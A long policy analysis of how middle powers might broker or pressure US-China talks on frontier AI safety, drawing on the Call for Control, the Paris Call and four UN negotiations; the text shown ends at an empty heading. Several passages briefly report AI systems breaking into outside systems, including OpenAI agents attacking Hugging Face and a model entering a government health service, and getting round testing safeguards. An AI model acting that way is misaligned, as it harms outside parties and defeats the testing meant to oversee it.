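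Kimmel adds that both governments may have reasons to talk without acting. Dialogue gives them something to include in a summit communiqué and makes them look responsible, and it can also delay binding rules. Some former American officials want talks mainly to learn about China. Jeannette Chu, a former export-control official at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that talking gives Washington a view of China's progress in AI, and asked whether it wanted to be cut off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. Chow reported the remark as an argument for dialogue, and it is one, but it also gives Chinese officials a strong reason to say as little as possible. This is the problem of concealment that Tallberg describes, and direct talks have no go-between to ease it.

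### Whether private experts can do the broker's work

Unofficial talks can continue when official ones stop. According to Kimmel, Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, counts twelve Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, recorded in 2026, R. David Edelman draws on seven years in one such dialogue on AI and national security. That period is long enough to include the rupture over Taiwan and the two-year gap in official AI talks.

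Participants in unofficial dialogues speak only for themselves, so they can raise ideas that an official would need permission to mention. They can also work out what the other side means by a phrase. Kimmel points out that Xi's "secure and controllable" might refer to protecting users or to protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats, and an agreement that used the phrase without settling which would be of little use. Over two years with no official dialogue, unofficial dialogues also identified critical risks for governments to take up.

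Experts can do some of a broker's work, such as trying out a proposal without committing anyone and drafting definitions for officials to borrow. But they often do not know the minimum their own governments would accept. They also cannot trade a concession on chips for a rule on testing, or promise a minister that the other side will keep its word. Officials from a third country have some of the same limits, though they can speak to both governments with their own government's authority.

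Kimmel's poll gives another reason for caution, since the Track II experts were more optimistic than the former negotiators about feasibility on nearly every topic. Perhaps these experts have seen openings that the negotiators, after years of bad meetings, no longer look for, but they have also never had to get a text approved by two suspicious bureaucracies. The poll cannot show which group is right, and Kimmel does not credit any of the twelve dialogues with producing an agreement between the governments. The article makes the more modest proposal that governments draw on outside experts but keep the decisions for themselves, perhaps starting with a public call for comments on what the talks should cover.

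That would help with a gap that Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, sees in the official plan. He told The Straits Times that the proposed alert system had no role for private companies. A government can hardly warn its rival about an accident if the developer has not reported it.

### Where each government wants the rules made

Washington objects to global rules on AI in principle. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and he said in Shenzhen that it opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The United States has also voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI. Trump says AI is "almost completely good" but has "some bad elements" that people must watch carefully, and that international rules would stifle the good part. He also wants to preserve the American lead. Before his September summit with Xi,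 he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). A dialogue with China fits these views better because it gives no international body authority over American companies.

Beijing wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, within a system that it calls fair and equitable. According to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), a reporter told Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, on 28 September that a two-country dialogue was closer to the American model and asked whether China had changed its position. Guo restated the preference for the UN and said that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), he describes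 those talks as an important pathway towards "AI for good and for all". He did not answer the reporter's other question, whether the talks would be enough for global governance.

China has also been building support elsewhere. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and pitched it to the developing world as a way to share the technology. In November the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers issued a joint statement backing a UN role in governing military AI, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Washington might see these moves as a campaign to isolate it, though a government that believes in the UN would also look for partners there. The public record does not settle which motive matters more.

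For now, the bilateral dialogue is the only place where both governments say they want to discuss AI risks with each other. That gives it an advantage over the UN, which does not depend on either government changing its mind about global rules.

### The states outside the channel

The obvious objection to a US-China channel is that AI accidents can also affect other countries. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service, although the company said it had no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. Australia is not part of the US-China arrangement, so it would have to rely on its own ties with Washington for a warning. The arrangement also would not oblige Australia, or anyone else outside it, to report their own incidents. Governments outside the arrangement can write their own terms, as those behind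 the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models are trying to do, but they cannot make the United States and China apply them.

Even between the two powers, the channel's purpose is vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public document specifying who would staff it, what counted as a reportable incident, or how either government should respond to an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

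Suppose a swarm of AI agents under test in California breaks into a Chinese company's servers. Something similar happened in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. If nobody in Washington calls Beijing, the Chinese government may conclude that the American government ordered the attack. But if the two governments must report every escape, each will reveal weaknesses in its best laboratories to its rival, and will be tempted to define "escape" narrowly. They might also disagree about whether deliberate acts count as incidents. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, an accusation China called groundless. Washington might well want to count such campaigns as incidents, which Beijing would surely oppose.

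Supporters of direct talks can reply that the channel is meant to start small. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that an alert system does not require strategic trust, only a recognition that both countries are vulnerable. He would begin with named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. Kimmel proposes a working group that starts with exchanges of information that require little of either side and moves on to closer technical and political cooperation. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published just before the September summit, likewise advises low expectations but argues that talks could help prepare for more serious coordination.

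The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for widening a deal between two rivals. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. States without nuclear weapons then won changes, including a binding promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament, and the treaty opened for signature in 1968. Nearly every country has since joined. India thought the bargain unfair, never signed, and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

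The analogy supports direct talks up to a point. Two hostile powers wrote the core of a global agreement, probably faster than a large conference would have. But they still had to persuade other states, which wanted something in return. An AI standard would need the same kind of bargaining to cover countries that host large data centres or run powerful models that anyone can download. Washington and Moscow wanted other countries to join their treaty, but Trump has said the United States will not allow global regulation of AI.

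## The case for middle powers bargaining as a bloc

Supporters of a bloc point to that refusal. They argue that if Washington rejects global rules outright, a go-between has little to relay, and the two powers may never write rules that protect anyone else. They think other states should work out what they want and make sure the two powers lose something by ignoring them.

Bargaining theory gives this some support. In the earlier example, state A would accept no disclosure rule below 65 and state B none above 55, so their limits did not overlap. Suppose a group of other countries lets B's developers sell to them only if B accepts a rule, and those sales are worth 15 points to B. B would then accept anything up to 70, which opens a bargaining zone between 65 and 70. A bloc with something to withhold can therefore create an overlap, while a broker can only look for an existing one.

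Middle powers need to act together because few of them could make a developer accept a safety test on their own. Suppose a test delays a new model by a month and costs the developer 8 per cent of a year's revenue. The developer would lose less by leaving a country that provides 1 per cent of that revenue than by waiting, but it would lose more by leaving thirty countries that together provide 30 per cent, as long as all of them keep the requirement.

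Middle powers also have interests that they would have to put aside to act as brokers. They will use models built elsewhere to run hospitals and power grids, so they want warnings of accidents, access for their own testers and some assurance that nobody will cut them off. Helping Washington and Beijing reach a deal would give them no particular claim to any of these.

### How the Call for Control came about

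Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb started the closest thing to such a bloc. Støre said concerns raised by people at AI companies had prompted the initiative, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

Canada was among the first to join. Støre told the Wall Street Journal that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, replied to his message within ten minutes to say that Canada would take part. Reporter.gr, a Greek news site that relayed the Journal's interviews, adds that at about the same time Carney was discussing AI rules with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on the French islands of Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, off Newfoundland. Macron's government was meanwhile asking the UN Security Council to take up AI.

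Støre and Stubb published their two-page text on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems. Its signatories make three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
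- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

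Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, but the text is much more cautious. It contains only a request that UN members "explore" an institution, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. It is also odd to address the demand for mandatory testing to companies, since they can promise to run tests but only governments can make them mandatory.

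Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had signed at the launch, according to the Finnish president's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The total includes both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. More than half of the countries were European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain and Moldova. The others were Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, South Africa, Kenya, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

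The group did not include the United States, China, Britain or France. It also lacked India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, which left it short of big markets and chipmakers. It did have members from Africa, the Gulf and Central Asia, and the drafters addressed poorer countries' interests by warning against widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. Pakistan's foreign minister raised a related concern two days later, complaining about "denial of technology".

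### From the Call to Paris and Bridgetown

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the Call the day it came out and repeated its wording on a new institution, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The US government did not welcome it. Two days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, told the UN that rapid progress was no reason to constrain AI with new global governance structures.

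Nine more countries signed soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, which does not name them. It reports that the United States and China were still absent in late October. By then Støre and Stubb had held a virtual meeting of leaders on what to do next. At the meeting, Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, suggested a pilot programme in which interested countries would share reports of AI failures and near misses, much as airlines and regulators study near misses between aircraft.

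Macron issued a similar declaration on 9 November. *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) lists the Call for Control among the efforts that laid the groundwork. Six countries signed the declaration: France and five that had signed the Call for Control at its launch (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ten AI companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google and Meta did not. Bessent joined the discussion, but neither the United States nor China signed.

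The companies promised to publish what they know about their models' abilities and risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models and build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the signatories will also publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a common public repository. The French safety group CeSIA complained, with some justification, that the declaration was too weak. The signatories set no shared limits on risk, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the Élysée's communiqué had no timetable or penalties.

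Later that month, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres called for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, and Macron said in a video message that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had now signed the Paris Call. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* also reports Macron's argument that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before they can enter a market. The September text did not include this condition, which is the first proposal in this series that would penalize a developer for refusing.

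### What kind of group this is

The Call's signatories do not work like a contact group. Støre and Stubb recruited them openly, invited every other leader to join, and published their position before any negotiation began. The United States and China, whose agreement matters most, are not among the signatories.

"Group of friends" fits better, since these governments support a cause. They are not yet a bloc like the G77, because they have no common negotiator and have not promised to vote together or refuse side deals. Some of them run large economies, but the Call is currently closer to a petition because it commits them to no action if companies or other governments ignore it.

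Turning a petition into a bloc would be hard. The members would have to agree on what they would accept as well as what they would like, and then keep to that agreement when Washington or Beijing offered one of them something better. Australia and Estonia rely on American protection, and China is one of Kazakhstan's biggest trading partners. The Paris Call is an early and rather weak sign of how this might go. When Macron asked for more specific promises, only a quarter of the original 20 countries signed on the first day. Some may have needed more time, since the later figure was 18 leaders.

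### Whether signing costs a state its standing as a broker

Signing commits a government to very little, but a government that asks UN members to explore a new institution is siding with Beijing on where the rules should be made, whatever its reasons. If it later offers to draft a text for the United States and China, American officials may suspect it of using the draft to establish the institution indirectly. Chinese officials also have reason to be wary, because 11 of the 20 original countries belong to NATO.

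Neither suspicion would disqualify a signatory as a broker, since a broker need not be neutral. A signatory could still help with incident reporting, which Washington and Beijing have said they want to do between themselves. It would have more trouble mediating a dispute about an international inspectorate.

Singapore seems to have lost the least. In The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Wong says Singapore signed because the risks cross borders, and that countries must keep looking for practical ways to build common ground and involve others. His pilot programme is the sort of thing a broker might propose, because it is small and voluntary and neither power would have to concede a principle to join. There is no sign yet that either is interested.

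Kazakhstan is the signatory that is hardest to dismiss as Western. It borders both China and Russia, has hosted talks on Syria's civil war and Iran's nuclear programme, and stores a reserve of low-enriched uranium under the IAEA's control. Because it already stores sensitive material for an international body, it is a plausible site for a shared testing centre, although it would have to import most of the expertise.

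The United Arab Emirates' reliance on American hardware matters much more than its signature on the Call. In 2024 its leading AI company, G42, agreed to remove Chinese equipment to win investment from Microsoft, and its planned data centres depend on American chips that need export licences. Beijing has good reason to doubt that the Emirates would resist American pressure, with or without the Call. The foreign minister signed for the Emirates, as the foreign ministers of Bahrain and Türkiye did for their countries. That may be a way to keep some distance from the text, or it may only reflect who was available.

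The United States boycotted the G20 summit that South Africa hosted in 2025, so South Africa had little standing in Washington to lose. It might be more useful as a broker within the group, between European governments that want testing and African governments that want access to the technology.

Norway has hurt its standing as a broker the most, mostly through what its prime minister said. It has mediated in conflicts from Colombia to the Middle East. But Støre told the Journal that he heard the American president say only beating China mattered. That may be a fair summary of Trump's position, but a government hoping to carry messages to the White House would have kept it private.

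These drawbacks are small for now because the group threatens nobody. If its members made market access conditional on safety rules, they would become parties to the dispute, with their own demands and allies to consult before changing any wording. The United States and China would then need someone else to mediate between them and the bloc. Switzerland might be able to do this, since it was not an original signatory and hosts the next AI summit. Members of a middle-power bloc become less able to act as brokers as the bloc succeeds at bargaining, so governments that want both roles will probably have to divide them.

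### What a bloc should ask for

Some people who want middle powers to organise don't think they should do so around safety. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues against enlisting middle powers for global safety deals. Work at Brookings and at Chatham House, a think tank in London, has stressed preserving choice. For a country that imports its AI, choice could mean being able to change suppliers, or to refuse one model without losing access to others.

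There are good reasons to put access first. A government can use its leverage only once. If the Netherlands uses its place in the chip industry to demand an inspectorate that Trump has already refused, it cannot use the same threat to secure access to models for Dutch companies. It may also provoke retaliation over a demand that had little chance of success.

However, access and safety are hard to separate. A hospital that depends on a foreign model needs to know whether the model is likely to break into other systems, and a choice of five suppliers is of little use if nobody can test their models. The objection is strongest against the Call's third demand, for a new institution, and weakest against incident reports and access for evaluators, which would help customers as much as safety campaigners.

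On 2 December, about three weeks after the Paris Call, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that eight European companies, including Airbus, Siemens, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, would work together on AI projects. Enikos.gr's *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026) quotes Macron as saying that Europeans do not want simply to consume other people's innovations. The French presidency put the gain at up to 150 billion euros a year in 2030–2035, a figure best treated as promotional. European laboratories would give Europe more say over safety rules, but also companies to protect. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to soften the EU's planned rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect firms like Mistral.

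Other critics think the Call's signatories should negotiate less and enforce more. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, says that governments are losing control of companies rather than of a technology. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already use European legislation and existing laws against hacking. He wants executives to face prison and their companies fines in the billions. His point about time is a good one, and it applies most to the EU members that signed, because they already have a law to enforce.

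A former OECD official who represented the organisation in G20 negotiations is more hopeful about new institutions. In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, she backs the Finnish and Norwegian proposal and recalls that governments set up the International Energy Agency soon after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, in 1989. Governments created both quickly, but the United States helped found them, so they are weak evidence of what other countries can build while Washington objects.

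### Whether countries that use frontier AI have leverage over those that build it

The countries pressing hardest for global safeguards mainly consume AI, and few host a leading developer. Many analysts therefore doubt that a standards body could achieve much without Washington and Beijing, according to Reporter.gr's account of the Journal's story. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* raises the same doubt about the Paris Call.

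The usual reply is that customers have power too. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe must assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover without needing US approval. European data-protection law similarly changed how American companies handle personal data.

Companies can push back, though, and their governments can push back harder. Meta withheld a model from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent, but Trump pulled the United States out of the deal on returning to office in 2025. The other G7 members, including Germany, France, Japan and Britain, were a stronger coalition than the one behind the Call, and they could have tried to apply the tax to American multinationals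 anyway. That June, under threat of retaliatory taxes, they agreed to exempt those companies from parts of it.

Conditions on market access also give a bloc more influence over sales than over research. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, before any customer could have refused to buy the model. A bloc could in principle require safeguards during development as a condition of later sales, but it would need inspectors, or at least honest reports, to know whether developers had complied. Models that anyone can download, including many Chinese ones, can also enter a market without the bloc's permission.

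Chip equipment looks like a stronger source of leverage, but it would be hard to use against American developers. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and it relies on mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. Both countries signed the Call. The Dutch government badly set back China's chip industry by withholding an export licence for these machines from 2019. But it did so at American urging, and the machines contain American parts, which gives Washington leverage over ASML as well. Cutting off the factories in Taiwan that supply American developers would also hurt almost every country in the bloc, so threatening to do it to get a safety test would not be very believable.

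Middle powers could also use their investments as leverage. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, owns shares in most of the big American technology companies, and Emirati state money has gone into OpenAI. Shareholders can easily ask companies awkward questions. Selling the shares would probably have less effect, since other investors would buy them, and Norwegian pensions could lose money if the price were low.

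Some of the most useful leverage may not require threats. Developers already want outside testers who can find a model's dangerous abilities before an attacker does, and customers want someone other than the seller to vouch for it. At the Paris meeting, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the country's AI Security Institute, and he plans to put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also pointed to her country's institute, but insisted that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Neither country was among the first signatories of either text. The bloc would be considerably stronger with both countries, but they may expect their testers to get better access to American laboratories if they stay out.

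## Whether brokers change outcomes: evidence from four UN negotiations

People who want a broker between Washington and Beijing think a skilled third party can produce agreements that would not otherwise exist. Those who would leave frontier AI to the two powers, or have other states bargain with them as a bloc, tend to think a broker mostly writes down what the main parties have already decided to accept.

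Four UN negotiations, on the law of the sea, tax, the future of the UN and cyber security, provide enough evidence for an informed guess about whether brokers change outcomes. They cannot settle the question, because nobody can know what would have happened without the brokers.

### The Evensen Group and the 200-mile zone

The General Assembly convened the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982. Nearly 150 states tried to reach consensus on a single treaty covering every use of the oceans, so a government could accept an article it disliked in return for one it wanted. The states started without even a basic draft, according to *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, a historical note Treves wrote for the UN.

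Jens Evensen, a Norwegian minister, supplied part of a draft text. During the 1975 session in Geneva, he chaired daily meetings of legal experts from about 40 countries across every region. They drafted articles on the exclusive economic zone, a belt up to 200 miles wide where a coastal state would control the fish, oil and minerals but other countries could still sail and fly through. Evensen continued to hold invitation-only meetings for years. *Informal private consultations in New York 5 and 6 December 1978* (Evensen, 1978) summarizes one that brought 25 delegations to Norway's UN mission.

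The chairman of the committee responsible for the zone had to produce a single negotiating text by the end of the 1975 session. Stevenson and Oxman (1975), in *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea*, report that he took account of the Evensen Group's articles and a text on straits from a group that Fiji and Britain chaired. Stevenson led the American delegation and Oxman was a member, so this is a participants' account.

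By the end of the 1974 session, delegates had all but formally accepted a 200-mile zone, provided they could settle other issues. Evensen did not create that understanding, but he turned it into treaty articles faster than anyone else could. On 1 May 1975, a week after the date on Evensen's paper, the chairman of the Group of 77 (1975) sent the committee a rival draft, but admitted that the group was still discussing it and had not reached consensus. Without Evensen, the conference would probably have agreed on much the same zone a session or two later.

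The details might have been different, though, and they mattered to a group of 49 countries that had no coast or little to gain from a zone. Until then, anyone could fish outside a coastal state's narrow territorial sea, so these countries would lose that freedom in the new zones. An unsigned memorandum from about 1977, *The Rights of the LLGDS in the Economic Zone*, argues their case. It compares three drafts that the committee chairman received in 1975. The G77's draft would have given landlocked states either the same fishing rights as local people or a fair share of the catch. Evensen's draft offered them access without calling it a right, and the chairman largely followed it.

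The memorandum criticises the group's "restricted membership" and adds that some members had themselves objected to the text. The memorandum is advocacy, and the G77 draft it supports was unfinished. Still, the complaint is plausible, and it fits Tallberg's warning that whoever finds a deal can also choose among possible deals. The 1982 treaty eventually gave landlocked states a right to share in the surplus fish that a neighbour does not catch itself.

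Evensen had less success in 1977 with negotiations on deep seabed mining. Industrial countries wanted their companies to have open access, while developing countries wanted an international authority in control. His group wrote a compromise that both sides accepted as a basis for further talks. According to *Issue Salience and Controversy* (Blavoukos and Bourantonis, 2015), the committee's chair, Paul Engo of Cameroon, then let the session end without a consolidated text and circulated his own, which leaned towards the most uncompromising developing countries. American officials considered leaving the conference. In response, the participants took the power to revise drafts away from individual chairs and gave it to a team of conference officers.

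Evensen used the same method each time, at the same conference, but succeeded only when the official drafter took up his text. In 1982 the conference adopted the treaty by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, mainly because of the seabed rules. Governments rewrote those rules in 1994 to satisfy the industrial countries, but the United States has still not joined. Evensen's compromise might not have won US support, because Ronald Reagan's election changed what the US government would accept.

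### The tax convention, where nobody brokered

African governments lose large sums to tax avoidance and illicit transfers, and for years they asked the UN to write rules on international tax. Richer countries preferred to keep the subject at the OECD, where they have more control. In November 2022 the African Group won a General Assembly resolution that opened discussions at the UN. The Assembly's economic committee voted down an American amendment, then adopted the resolution by consensus.

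A year later Nigeria, acting for the African Group, proposed that governments start drafting a convention. Britain offered an amendment to replace the binding convention with a non-binding "framework". The amendment would have removed the binding status that the sponsors most wanted, though it could pass for a compromise. Nigeria asked for a vote, and the committee rejected the amendment by 107 to 55, with 16 abstentions. The United States then asked for a vote on the resolution itself, which passed by 125 to 48, with nine abstentions. In December 2023 the full Assembly approved it by 111 to 46, with ten abstentions.

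Baumann, Novoselova and colleagues (2024), in *The Group of 77 and Global Dialogue*, call this a dramatic loss of control for the richer countries, which had often used the search for consensus to stop or weaken proposals they disliked. A diplomat from one of these countries felt "blindsided and frustrated". No third party looked for wording that both camps could accept, and the African Group had little reason to want a broker because it had enough votes to win.

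Baumann and colleagues also note that such victories are typically pyrrhic, since the losers can ignore the result. This has proved half true. In August 2024 a committee approved terms of reference for the convention by 110 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, so most of the earlier opponents no longer voted against it. EU governments joined the negotiations, which are due to produce a text in 2027, but the United States walked out in February 2025.

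If the sponsors had insisted on consensus, they would probably have got a non-binding framework or nothing. Voting worked better for them, at least on tax, because a country can change how it taxes a multinational's local business without American consent. Voting would be a poor model for frontier AI safety standards, which have to apply to laboratories in the United States and China.

### How the G77 reaches a position

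The African Group submitted the tax resolution in its own name and relied on the rest of the G77 to vote for it. Baumann and colleagues report that members often bypass the G77 on the issues they care about most, and use 36 interviews at UN offices in New York and Rome and an analysis of voting to explain why.

The G77 takes every decision by consensus. Members cannot submit comments in writing, and nobody circulates minutes, so a delegate who wants influence has to attend the meetings. One delegate from a small developing country said the regular coordination meetings alone would take up half her working week. Most missions cannot spare the staff to attend them all. The Global Observatory's *Can the G77 Be the Voice of a Rising Global South?*, a shorter account of the same research, puts the number of active members at 10 to 30 out of 134.

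Reaching a position can take days or weeks. The group then sends a negotiator who has no authorised fall-back position and must go back to the group for approval of any compromise. EU negotiators, by contrast, start with some room to give way.

Suppose, on the earlier disclosure scale, that nine members of a ten-member bloc would accept disclosure of up to 60, and one would accept no more than 35. The other side needs at least 40. Nine of the ten could make a deal, but if the bloc gives its negotiator a limit of 35, there is no overlap. A broker would have to persuade the reluctant member to accept more disclosure, or persuade the other nine to negotiate separately. Better wording in the meeting would not be enough.

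The most reluctant member does not always prevail. Baumann and colleagues found that active members sometimes override the others, and that the group sometimes cannot agree on a position, which leaves members free to speak for themselves. On resolutions that came to a vote, only about 10 per cent of members on average broke with the majority. Members evidently find it much easier to vote together than to agree on what to concede.

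Baumann and Novoselova (2026), in *Powerful but dysfunctional*, conclude that a few dominant members, limited participation and poorly informed positions within the G77 can undermine negotiations. Novoselova and Baumann (2026), in *Die G77 und der schwierige globale Dialog in den UN*, argue similarly, for German readers, that the group's internal processes hinder the dialogue it ought to make possible. The criticism is credible but somewhat one-sided. Sixteen of the interviews were with diplomats from richer countries and only ten with G77 delegates, so complaints about rigidity come disproportionately from the G77's negotiating counterparts. G77 delegates have complained that richer countries send junior diplomats who lack the standing to win support for a compromise at home.

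The shortage of staff may matter most for AI. One G77 delegate reportedly said, "I can't argue with G77 colleagues on artificial intelligence", because he had neither instructions from his capital nor a good analysis of the subject. A delegate in that position will tend to defend wording the group has used before. A broker could help by explaining a proposal to small missions before the bloc settles its position.

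### The Pact for the Future

The Pact was the main product of a 2024 summit on reforming the UN. It covered peace, development, finance and many other subjects, with AI provisions in an annex. Germany and Namibia facilitated the talks.

Namibia belonged to the G77, but this did not guarantee the group's cooperation. Two informal groups, both with G77 members, disagreed about the summit. Pakistan led a "Like-Minded Group" of 17 states, including Cuba, Egypt, Iran and Russia, which wanted to protect national sovereignty and doubted the summit's value. Singapore led a group of 55 small states that supported the summit. As chair of the G77 in 2023, Cuba wrote to the facilitators asking them to stop their consultations. People interviewed by Baumann and colleagues said that nobody had told Namibia the letter was coming and that other G77 members privately complained about it.

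The summit was delayed by a year, from September 2023 to September 2024. When the facilitators put a draft on the summit's scope under a silence procedure, members of the Like-Minded Group broke silence and the talks continued. In the last weeks before the summit, delegations broke silence again over drafts of the Pact, and the facilitators were still revising the text. The G77 negotiated jointly on development and digital cooperation but had no common position on peace and security.

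On the opening day, Russia and a few other states proposed an amendment stating that the UN must not intervene in matters essentially within a country's own jurisdiction. They also objected to how the facilitators had produced the text. The Republic of the Congo, on behalf of the African Group, moved that the Assembly not consider the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, according to UNU-CPR's *The Pact for the Future* (2026), a case study from the UN's own university. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote.

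The African Group was well placed to propose this motion. Its members had often abstained on resolutions about Ukraine, so Russia could not dismiss the motion as Western pressure as easily as if Germany had proposed it. The motion probably did more to preserve the appearance of consensus than to save the Pact, since an amendment with so little support would almost certainly have failed anyway.

The effect of Germany and Namibia is harder to judge. Without them, the Assembly's president would have appointed another pair, who would have faced the same deadline and the same divisions. They produced a text that 193 governments let pass, but doing so weakened its content somewhat. Midway through the talks, Baumann and colleagues observed that the second revision had grown longer without containing more concrete commitments.

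### The cyber talks

The UN's talks on cybersecurity resemble a negotiation on AI more closely, because they concern a fast-changing technology that private companies mostly own. The leading powers also suspect one another of using the rules to gain an advantage.

At first, small groups of government experts handled UN talks on cybersecurity. One group agreed on 11 voluntary norms in 2015, but the next failed in 2017 to agree on how international law applies to cyberattacks. In 2018 Russia and the United States took rival resolutions to the General Assembly. Russia wanted a working group open to every UN member, while the United States wanted another group of 25 experts. The Assembly adopted both, Russia's by 119 votes to 46 and the American one by 138 to 12. The UN has 193 members, so at least 64 must have voted for both.

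Jürg Lauber, a Swiss ambassador, chaired the open working group. His most useful step was to keep the material everyone could accept in the group's report and move much of the disputed material into a summary under his own name, which needed nobody's approval. The group agreed on its report in March 2021, and the American-backed expert group agreed on another that May. Later that year the United States and Russia sponsored a joint resolution, which the Assembly adopted by consensus.

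Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the UN, chaired a second open working group from 2021 to 2025. He kept it going after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and obtained consensus on a report each year. While he was chair, governments set up a directory of officials to contact during a cyber incident. The directory opened in 2024 and resembles part of what the United States and China are now discussing for AI.

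The two camps then disagreed about what should follow. France and many other countries wanted a permanent programme to put the existing norms into practice, whereas Russia wanted a body that could work towards a treaty. In July 2025 the working group agreed on a final report that created a single permanent forum. Gafoor secured this agreement over successive drafts by dropping proposals that would have prevented it, including one for a subgroup on norms and international law.

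Of the four cases, this one gives the strongest evidence that brokers matter. Each camp had shown that it could win a vote for its own forum, so without a chair acceptable to both, the UN might well have ended up with two forums again. But neither the United States nor Russia had to give up a cyber operation to reach consensus. The norms remain voluntary, and the disagreement over international law that caused the 2017 talks to fail continues in the new forum.

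### What the four cases have in common

| Negotiation | Who brokered | What they did to the text | How it ended | Likely outcome without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the sea, 1973–82 | Evensen, with experts from about 40 invited countries | Drafted articles on the economic zone; a later seabed compromise failed | Treaty adopted 130–4, with 17 abstentions | A similar zone, later, perhaps kinder to landlocked states |
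| UN tax convention, 2022–23 | Nobody | Sponsors kept the word "convention" and defeated Britain's amendment 107–55 | Committee vote of 125–48; Assembly vote of 111–46 | Not applicable; insisting on consensus would probably have meant a non-binding text |
| Pact for the Future, 2022–24 | Germany and Namibia; the African Group on the last day | Repeated redrafting after broken silence; Russia's amendment set aside 143–7 | Adopted without a vote | A similar Pact, perhaps after a divisive vote |
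| Cyber security, 2018–25 | Swiss and Singaporean chairs of groups open to all | Removed disputed material and merged plans for a permanent forum | Reports agreed by consensus in 2021 and 2025 | Probably rival forums |

No broker in these cases clearly turned a major power's firm refusal into acceptance. Brokers did affect how soon governments agreed, whether they had to vote, which details went into the text and whether rivals stayed in the same forum. These gains are worthwhile, especially keeping the great powers in a single forum, but they depend on the main parties already seeing some advantage in a deal. The cases give little reason to expect a broker to persuade the United States or China to accept an inspectorate it opposes.

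### When a chair can push for a preferred outcome

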